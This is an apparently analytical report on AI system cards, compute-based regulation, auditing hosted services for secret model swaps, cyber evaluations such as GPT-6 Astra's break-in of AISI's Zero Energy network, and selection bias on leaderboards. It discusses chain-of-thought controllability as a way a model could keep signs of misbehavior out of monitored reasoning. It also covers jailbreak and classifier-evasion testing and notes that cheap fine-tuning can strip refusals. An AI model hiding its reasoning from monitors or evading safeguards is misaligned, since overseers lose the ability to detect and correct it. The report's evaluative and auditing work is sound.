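OpenAI sometimes leaves a model out of a test and explains why. For example, it did not run the hardest biology tests on Luna, and readers can check its reasoning against the published scores.

OpenAI gives less explanation for leaving Luna out of its results on chain-of-thought controllability, saying the omission is "in line with previous system cards". Chain-of-thought controllability is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on command. In one example, the model had to alternate upper- and lowercase letters in its reasoning while it solved a physics problem. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and a model that controls it well could keep those signs out. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 23.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.

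Luna is weaker than Sol at most things, so it probably scores below 23.2%. But that guess is too uncertain to rely on for anything important, because the figure rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, adjacent models in the same product line.

Readers can use test results for one version of a model to estimate another version's dangerous abilities. Results for a stronger version can give a rough upper limit, but those for a weaker version give only a lower limit. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version, so readers had only a lower limit for Pro's abilities. Readers can assume that safeguards carry over between versions only if the developer says so. A missing result may mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and didn't publish the score.

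### What the law counts as a model

Two laws now require some of this documentation, and each has to define the thing a developer must document. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models" since August 2025. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
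|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ operations in training, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Computing that counts | Pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data | The original training run and the developer's later modifications |
| New versions | Later work by the same developer belongs to the same model | A new report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model |
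| Main audience | Regulators and companies that build on the model | The public |
| Open-weight models | Partly exempt, unless they pose systemic risk | No exemption |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run. If GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6 Astra with more reinforcement learning, the two are one model in the EU, despite their different names. Luna is a different model from Astra if it had its own pre-training run, even though it shares the GPT-6 name. This definition matches the technical facts better than brand names do, but the public usually can't apply it because developers of hosted models rarely disclose which products share a pre-training run.

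The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. They don't have to publish the detailed documentation, which includes the computing and energy used, but must give it to regulators on request. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Its signatories update the documentation as a model changes and keep old versions of it for ten years. A regulator could therefore work out what changed between two releases, which Islam and Zaman often could not do.

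The Code also lets a signatory do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed in full. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmark tests, and the developer must know of no difference that would make it riskier. OpenAI made a similar argument for not running the hardest biology tests on Luna. Both approaches have the same weakness, since a benchmark of abilities can miss a change in how the model tends to behave.

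A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the detailed documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. The Commission doesn't accept research-only licenses or licenses that add restrictions above a certain number of users. The exemption treats open weights as a partial substitute for documentation, but Islam and Zaman's results suggest they are a poor one, because the training details that open-weight developers most often omit can't be recovered from the weights.

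Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model must document the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the large Apertus model, that threshold is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the threshold, and could be enough to remove its refusals. The rule spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it exempts the low-compute changes that can matter most for safety.

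It also assumes that the company knows how much computing the original model took. Only two of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit documented this adequately. Where a company can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

SB 53's disclosure requirements are simpler and more public. When a developer releases a frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all this in a system card and remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", so it is unclear whether an update like the one to GPT-6 Sol and Luna in October would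 need its own report if those models are above the threshold.

### Strong models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

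Outsiders understandably got this wrong. The calculation that works for Apertus requires the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If an analyst's guess at each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of nine. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations could then mean anything from 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.7 × 10²⁷, and the analyst couldn't tell which side of California's threshold the model was on.

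Errors of that kind should include both overestimates and underestimates, but Kaplan described estimates that were mostly too high. One likely cause is that analysts assume a very capable model must have taken a huge training run. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and an analyst who underrates those will overestimate the computing used. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators see its models, and outsiders can't verify Kaplan's figures. But a company that wanted to look less regulated than its rivals would gain little from a false statement that regulators could ask it to document.

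SB 53 doesn't require a report on a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, even if the model is among the best in the world, because the law doesn't count it as a "frontier model". Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for those below the threshold without breaking this requirement.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it also covers models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. That margin won't last long if algorithms keep improving. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

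Lowering the compute thresholds would help for a while but would bring in the wrong developers. A limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover the large Apertus model, whose developers already publish far more than either law requires. Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable measure, because a small model can gain much of its ability from a large teacher model. The EU partly addresses this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

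Compute is a practical trigger for regulation because a developer can calculate it in advance and a regulator can audit it afterwards. Dangerous capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but if they were the trigger, a developer would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law covered it. A developer that tested carelessly would also find fewer dangerous capabilities and so face fewer duties.

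It would be better to base disclosure duties on the developer. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the companies with the most compute are likely to keep building the strongest models, even if no single training run is enormous. SB 53 already singles out companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawmakers could require those companies to report on every general-purpose model they release, including small ones, and to state which earlier results and safeguards still apply. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change SB 53's definitions, and the European Commission can adjust its own threshold without a new act of parliament.

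## Checking which model a hosted service is running

A system card describes a named model, so it helps customers only if the service they use runs that model. An API returns an answer and a model name, but the name is just text that the provider's software adds to the reply.

People who download a model can check more than people who use a hosted one, because the publisher can post a checksum, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the checksum, so two files with matching checksums are almost certainly identical. A match doesn't guarantee that the file works. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), which examines faulty quantized models in public collections, treats whether two files are the same and whether they work as separate questions.

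### Why the name and the model may not match

A mismatch can be an accident, a way to save money or a fraud:

- A provider updates a model and keeps the old name.
- A company that hosts an open-weight model quantizes it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts may also fine-tune a model, rewrite users' prompts or change the default settings.
- A bug in the software that runs the model spoils its answers, although the weights are correct.
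- A router sends some requests to another model, for example because the requested one is overloaded.
- A reseller charges for an expensive model and runs a cheap one.

The reseller has the strongest motive to substitute a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists September 2026 prices of $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 cents for gpt-oss-120b. A reseller who served gpt-oss-120b in place of Opus would pay less than 1% of Opus's price for the output.

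Users can't reliably identify a hosted model by asking it what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually identify their family and developer but not their size or whether they were quantized. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often made other companies' models give the wrong name.

### How an equality test works

A customer can't tell which model a service is running by comparing one of its answers with one from the real model, because models pick words partly at random. Turning the randomness off doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues turned it off for two small models and put the same 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in chips and software.

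Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared large sets of answers. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the service, and as many from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the published weights on the tester's own computer. Both must use the same settings.
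3. Measure the distance between the two sets. The best measure they found lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where the text is the same. If answers resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set, the distance is large.
4. Set a threshold. The tester repeatedly draws two sets from the reference alone, to see how large a distance chance can produce. At a 5% significance level, the service fails if its distance is larger than 95% of these.

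In a simplified version, a tester repeatedly asks a model to pick A or B. The reference model picks A in 700 of 1,000 answers, but the service picks A in only 20 of 50. A service running the same model would pick A about 35 times. By a standard statistical test, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 audits. But if the service sent only one request in ten to a model that picks A 40% of the time, it would pick A about 33 or 34 times in 50, which is too close to 35 to distinguish from chance.

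A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations with five open-weight models, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to the text). For most pairs of models, it detected a swap every time, but it detected swaps within the Llama family only about three times in four.

They then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one service) from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of the small Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Each audit cost less than $1, and anyone can repeat the test with the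 published code.

Cai and colleagues found that such tests are much less likely to detect subtle changes. For smaller models quantized to 8 bits, the tests detected the change less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. They also trained classifiers to distinguish original from quantized models by their output, and these did no better than chance.

For a closed model, the only trusted reference is usually the developer's own API. A customer can compare a reseller's GPT-6 Sol with OpenAI's, but can check OpenAI itself only by comparing its current answers with earlier ones. That comparison may reveal a change, but it can't show that the earlier answers came from the advertised model.

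### What audits of resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers through the code behind 187 research papers. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't offer it, or at lower prices. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed before the study ended.

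In late 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from each of three resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen prompts and compares the answers with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the check. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price for it.

To check their methods, the researchers set up honest and dishonest endpoints. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of the honest endpoints and missed 5% of the swaps. At a 3% error rate, about one of 24 honest endpoints would be wrongly flagged, so false positives can hardly explain 11 failures. The equality test missed 18.7% of the swaps. However, the researchers tested only three kinds of swap, and a fingerprint match can't prove which model a reseller runs.

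An endpoint can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 83.8% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with little or no reasoning to save money. The model also gave less harmful answers to one kind of jailbreak through the resellers than through Google, so a safety researcher who relied on a reseller could have overestimated the model's safety.

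Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks questions near the limit of what a model knows, where a cheaper model tends to give different answers. Among 16 commercial endpoints, the test caught all 155 model swaps that would save a provider money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

Miao and colleagues asked just five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or a color, 50 times each. Models differ in what they choose "at random", so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in all 240 possible swaps of one model for another. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents to collect the reference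 answers.

Harmless changes can easily make the right model fail the test. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek's Flash model to answer directly or in lowercase, it failed at least 99% of its audits. A reseller that adds a short instruction to every request could therefore look as if it had swapped models, so a failed audit is a good reason to ask the reseller questions but not enough to accuse it of fraud.

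### Hosts of the same open-weight model

Companies that host an open-weight model start from the same published file, but their results can differ greatly. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers the many choices that affect a test score, including the choice of host. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on a set of difficult science questions through 15 hosts, and The Decoder reported that scores ranged from around 80% to below 40%. On a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b had a median score of 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at the lowest-scoring host, according to a chart from Artificial Analysis that Willison reproduced.

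Moonshot AI began checking other companies' versions of its models after users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls. A tool call is a request that a model writes for another program, such as a calendar, which rejects the request if the format is wrong. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 test requests to each host and measures the share of tool calls in the correct format and how closely the host's version matches Moonshot's own API in when it calls a tool.

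| Kimi K2 (0905 version), November 2025 | Tool calls in the correct format | Agreement on when to call a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 100% | About 84% between repeated runs |
| Fireworks | 100% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 100% | 69.5% |
| vLLM (free software for running models) | 76.0% | At least 80% |
| SGLang (free software for running models) | 73.1% | At least 80% |
| Together | 72.0% | At least 80% |
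| Nebius | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own API agree only about 84% of the time because of randomness, so Moonshot accepts any agreement rate above 80%. At Together and three other hosts, between 71.9% and 72.9% of calls were in the correct format, close to the results for vLLM and SGLang. These hosts were probably running ordinary free software without the extra step that forces a model to follow a format, which would explain the formatting errors without a swapped model.

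vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces part of the problem to Kimi K2's chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Its remedy was to use copies of the model with an updated template. In this case the host had the right weights, but another part of the download needed fixing.

A host's result with one model doesn't reliably predict its results with another. Together had the lowest share of correctly formatted calls in Moonshot's test of the 0905 version, but one of the best scores in Epoch AI's test of GLM-4.6. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that a host's suitability depends on the task, changes over time, and can't be inferred from its price.

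Moonshot later found that many strange test results came from users choosing the wrong settings, so it now enforces some settings in its API. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that the company released with Kimi K2.6. They include reading text in images, long mathematics problems that expose damage from quantization, and programming tasks. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers start using the models.

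Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it has an interest in making rival hosts look unreliable. It published half of the original test requests, which helps because hosts can check the results themselves, but independent tests help more. Artificial Analysis (2026) compares hosts with its own installation of the official weights. *Forty Questions* (2026) needed no installation and tested 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, for a total of $7.20. One of its methods compared each endpoint's answers with those from other hosts of the same model. This method works when most hosts run the model properly, but it would miss a fault that they all share.

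A host's output can differ from the reference without being worse, as *DiFR* (2025) points out about its own audit of Llama hosts. But poor hosting can distort comparisons between models. People with secret test questions may run Chinese open-weight models on third-party hosts that promise not to keep the data. If these hosts run the models badly, the gap between open and closed models will look larger than it is, according to *How far behind are open models*.

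### When only some requests are switched

Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 75%. A tester wants a 5% significance level and 80% power. The number of prompts to send to both the reference and the service is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If the service has switched every request,

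n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

If the service switches only one request in ten, its average accuracy falls by just half a point, to 79.5%. The tester then needs

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.163) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 100,000.

Detecting a difference one-tenth the size takes about 100 times as many prompts. Sending the same prompts to the service and the reference model would reduce these numbers somewhat, but few customers would pay for even a tenth as many. Checking accuracy is therefore unlikely to reveal that a provider is sending a small share of requests to a different model.

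Equality tests also lose power when the service mixes models. In Cai and colleagues' experiment with larger models, when a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

Tests that look for telltale answers need far fewer requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the example of a very small Qwen model and its 4-bit copy. On a well-chosen prompt, an answer from the copy gave it away 42% of the time. If the copy handles one request in ten, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of at least one such answer is

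ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42) ≈ 72.

On another prompt, the test detected the copy only 6% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. A tester also needs more than 72 requests if the original model sometimes gives the answers used to identify the copy.

Miao and colleagues could also estimate the share of switched requests. In their simulations, 500 answers to each of the five questions, or 2,500 requests in total, gave a typical error of less than two percentage points, small enough to detect a share of 10%. Those requests would cost less than 50 cents for any of the four models they priced.

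These estimates assume that the service switches requests at random. A dishonest reseller could recognize the test questions and send them to the real model. Routing by difficulty can also skew the estimates without any dishonesty, because the router may classify "pick a letter" as an easy question and a customer's legal problem as a hard one. The tester would then measure how many test questions were switched, which is a poor guide to how many of the customer's own requests were.

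### Three bugs that Anthropic missed

A provider knows which models it runs but may still not notice that customers are getting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that overlapped for several weeks.

The first began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

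The second bug, introduced on August 25, sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so that a Thai word might appear in an English answer. The third arose when a change that Anthropic deployed at about the same time exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip. The fault could remove the most probable word from the candidates for Claude's next word. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

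Users had complained since early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only late in the month. Its tests hadn't picked up the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The first bug affected only some requests, which helps explain the delay. If it had reduced accuracy on those requests from 80% to 75%, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.04 percentage points when 0.8% of requests were affected. Detecting a drop that small would take about 16 million prompts per sample. Even with 16% of requests affected, it would take about 40,000 prompts per sample. But some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

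Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but the technical detail in its account makes it unlikely that these bugs came from deliberate cost-cutting. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use.

### What would let customers check

| Remedy | What it shows | Main cost |
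|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | Which version the provider has promised | Keeping old versions running |
| Label on each answer | Which model or host the service reports | Almost nothing |
| Signed record | That the provider made a particular claim and nobody has altered it | Little computing, but a common standard |
| Secure hardware | Which software and weights a server has loaded | Special chips and a small loss of speed |
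| Cryptographic spot checks | Whether the provider ran the promised computation on sampled requests | Under 1% of throughput in one test, plus the provider's cooperation |

A snapshot protects customers from planned updates but wouldn't have protected them from Anthropic's bugs, which were in the servers and software around the models.

Labels are most useful for catching accidental errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used one fixed OpenRouter host for each run, with fallbacks turned off, and checked the host's label on 200 runs. All of them matched. If OpenRouter's labels are accurate, this rules out accidental mixing, but the host could still have quantized the model, and a dishonest reseller can write any label.

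A signed record would make such a lie riskier. The provider would digitally sign each answer together with the time, the model version and a checksum of the weights. The record could still be false, but the provider couldn't later deny having made it, and a customer could use it as evidence in a dispute. If the provider reported the checksum honestly, customers could also tell when a model had been updated without a change of name. The checksum wouldn't disclose the weights, so developers of closed models could adopt signed records too.

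Secure hardware gives customers stronger evidence. The chip runs the model in a sealed-off area, calculates a checksum of the software and weights in it, and signs the result with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares this checksum with the one the model's developer has published. Cai and colleagues tested the method with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first word took 16% longer to appear. The slowdown may differ for large models, which run across many chips.

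Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and someone independent would need to inspect the software. The method also doesn't detect faults in the software. For example, a secure chip would have correctly certified that Anthropic's servers were running the program with the compiler fault.

Cryptographic proofs don't need special chips, but they used to be far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total proving time by checking only a small, random fraction of requests. This will probably catch a provider that cheats often. It may miss one that cheats very rarely, but such a provider saves little money.

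For now, researchers who depend on a hosted model mostly have to protect themselves against being served a different one. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the service's address, the claimed version and the date, keeping the raw answers, and repeating a short identity test every day or every few thousand requests. Such tests now cost a few cents, a small expense for a study that would be worthless if the answers came from the wrong model.

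## Whether a test result holds for the version people use

Test results can mislead a customer even when a hosted service runs exactly the model it advertises. A score depends on the snapshot tested, its reasoning setting, the tools it was given, whether safeguards were on, and how much effort the tester put into getting good results. A customer whose setup differs may get better or worse performance than the score suggests.

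Two checkpoints of a model, saved at different points in its development, can have the same name but perform differently. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an older checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's 32-step corporate network in three of ten attempts and a newer one in six. With so few attempts, two equally capable checkpoints could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the newer one is more capable. But the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

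Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute let several models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the corporate network and plotted the steps they completed against the tokens they used. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported only the steps each model had completed by then.

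Uneven effort can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Stoltz and colleagues describe an attempt to replicate seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. The replicators didn't see the improvements, because the papers had given the original models much lower scores than others had already reported. Differences in prompt wording, limits on input length, or code that fails to recognize a correct answer can all produce such low scores.

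### What a model can do and what a service allows

A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing stops it. Testers switch the safeguards off, because a refusal would hide an ability. In a safeguard test, they leave all the safeguards on and try to get past them, to find out what the service will let a user do.

In both capability and safeguard tests, finding a problem is more conclusive than not finding one. A model that breaks into a network during a capability test is clearly able to do so, but one that fails might succeed with better tools or more time. Likewise, a single jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a safeguard that blocks 1,000 attempts might still fail against a different one.

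According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models AISI had tested on cybersecurity tasks. A configuration issue didn't affect that result, but it kept AISI from verifying how well the final safeguards worked in the finished product.

### The Zero Energy result

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than the 32-step network and no planted way in. It imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026)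 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks.

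Three conditions affect how far these results apply:

- AISI tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards off. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network and responding to the attack.
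- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker with a foothold in the network would, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

The result is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a fairly well-built network without human help. If its true success rate on Zero Energy were below 78%, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they provide little evidence about how many other networks the model could break into, and more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't help with that.

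AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The setup error somewhat weakens this support, because the part of OpenAI's definition that AISI cites concerns "end-to-end" attacks, which normally include getting into the network. AISI plans to test attacks starting outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

The result doesn't show that a ChatGPT subscriber could do the same. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, a few days before launch. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported a similar plan for GPT-6 Astra in September. Approved security workers therefore have the access closest to the tested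 configuration, and OpenAI still monitors them.

The test also doesn't show whether the model could avoid detection. The median attack took 15.4 hours, which gives a security team time to notice something, but a company whose staff leave in the evening might notice nothing until morning. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer possible ways in but also less to search through.

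Some conditions, such as the lack of internet access, made the test harder for the models than a real attack would be. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the two Astra models on this network, although the floor would be lower without the extra starting access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weaker evidence, because AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and Sol never did, which also makes the gap between them look bigger than it is on broader tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges that use real software and hardware, where Astra was clearly stronger but Sol was far from harmless. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the most difficult category, called Elite.

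### Fable 5's score of zero

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tasks with classifiers blocking flagged requests. The same weights, offered as Mythos 5, had what Anthropic called the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The two results are compatible because Fable 5's lack of progress was due to the classifiers.

The result of zero applied to API customers who had not set up a fallback. Most people who used Fable in Anthropic's apps could still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give them.

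The evaluation also involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, so it tested only whether the classifiers recognize undisguised hacking. That test is necessary, since a filter that missed undisguised attacks would be useless, but a criminal whose first request is blocked will probably reword it and try again.

Anthropic reported other tests that did include evasion. An outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding defenses. Fable complied with none, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could rewind or restart the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple,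 sometimes no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, but said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks.

A classifier has more chances to catch an attack that takes more requests. Suppose an attack needs ten harmful requests and the classifier misses each one half the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten get through is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But if the attacker finds a disguise that works on every request, the classifier may miss all ten. This is why developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks, and why a low attack success rate on individual requests can be falsely reassuring.

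Amazon's researchers found a simple evasion technique within days of the launch, which showed how little a test can guarantee if it includes no attempts at evasion. Anthropic's result of zero could be accurate for the tasks tested and still not predict that such a technique would work.

For requests that the classifiers don't flag, tests of Mythos are a better guide to Fable than the zero. Anthropic said that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. It also measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved, for example by deceiving users, and inferred that Fable would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for answers Fable writes itself, but it doesn't cover those that Opus writes.

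### The best of 27 private versions

A developer can also make a model look better than it is by privately testing many variants and publishing the best score. The best-known case involves Meta's Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests.

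In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several variants at once without publishing all the scores. In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for models that handle images. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard.

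Picking the highest score introduces a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus a random error, and the highest score usually belongs to a variant whose error was large and positive. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 10 points, the average error of the winner is about

- 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 points for the best of two variants
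- 10 × 1.54 ≈ 15 points for the best of ten
- 10 × 2.00 = 20 points for the best of 27.

A company whose 27 variants all deserve 1,300 points would therefore publish a score of about 1,320 on average, without having improved anything.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If the reported margins of error are 95% intervals, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so chance alone could explain the gap. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

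Their simulation of the effect is harder to use because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized and had entered its own models on the site. They disclosed this, and their affiliation doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the highest-scoring variant.

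The 20-point figure does depend on independent errors. When every variant answers the same fixed set of questions, related variants tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors rise and fall together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the bias shrinks to

20 × √(1 − ρ),

which is about 14 points at a correlation of 0.5 and about 6 points at 0.9. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate the correction in a different way. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. Errors on Chatbot Arena are probably closer to independent, because each variant gets different users and requests.

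Small score gaps between models are often a bigger problem for a ranking than hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard, which used fixed questions. In 391 of the pairs, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even without hidden selection.

Developers normally test several variants before choosing one, but using the same votes to choose a variant and to report its score biases the score. A developer can avoid this by choosing a variant first and then scoring it on new votes. The new score will be lower on average, but unbiased.

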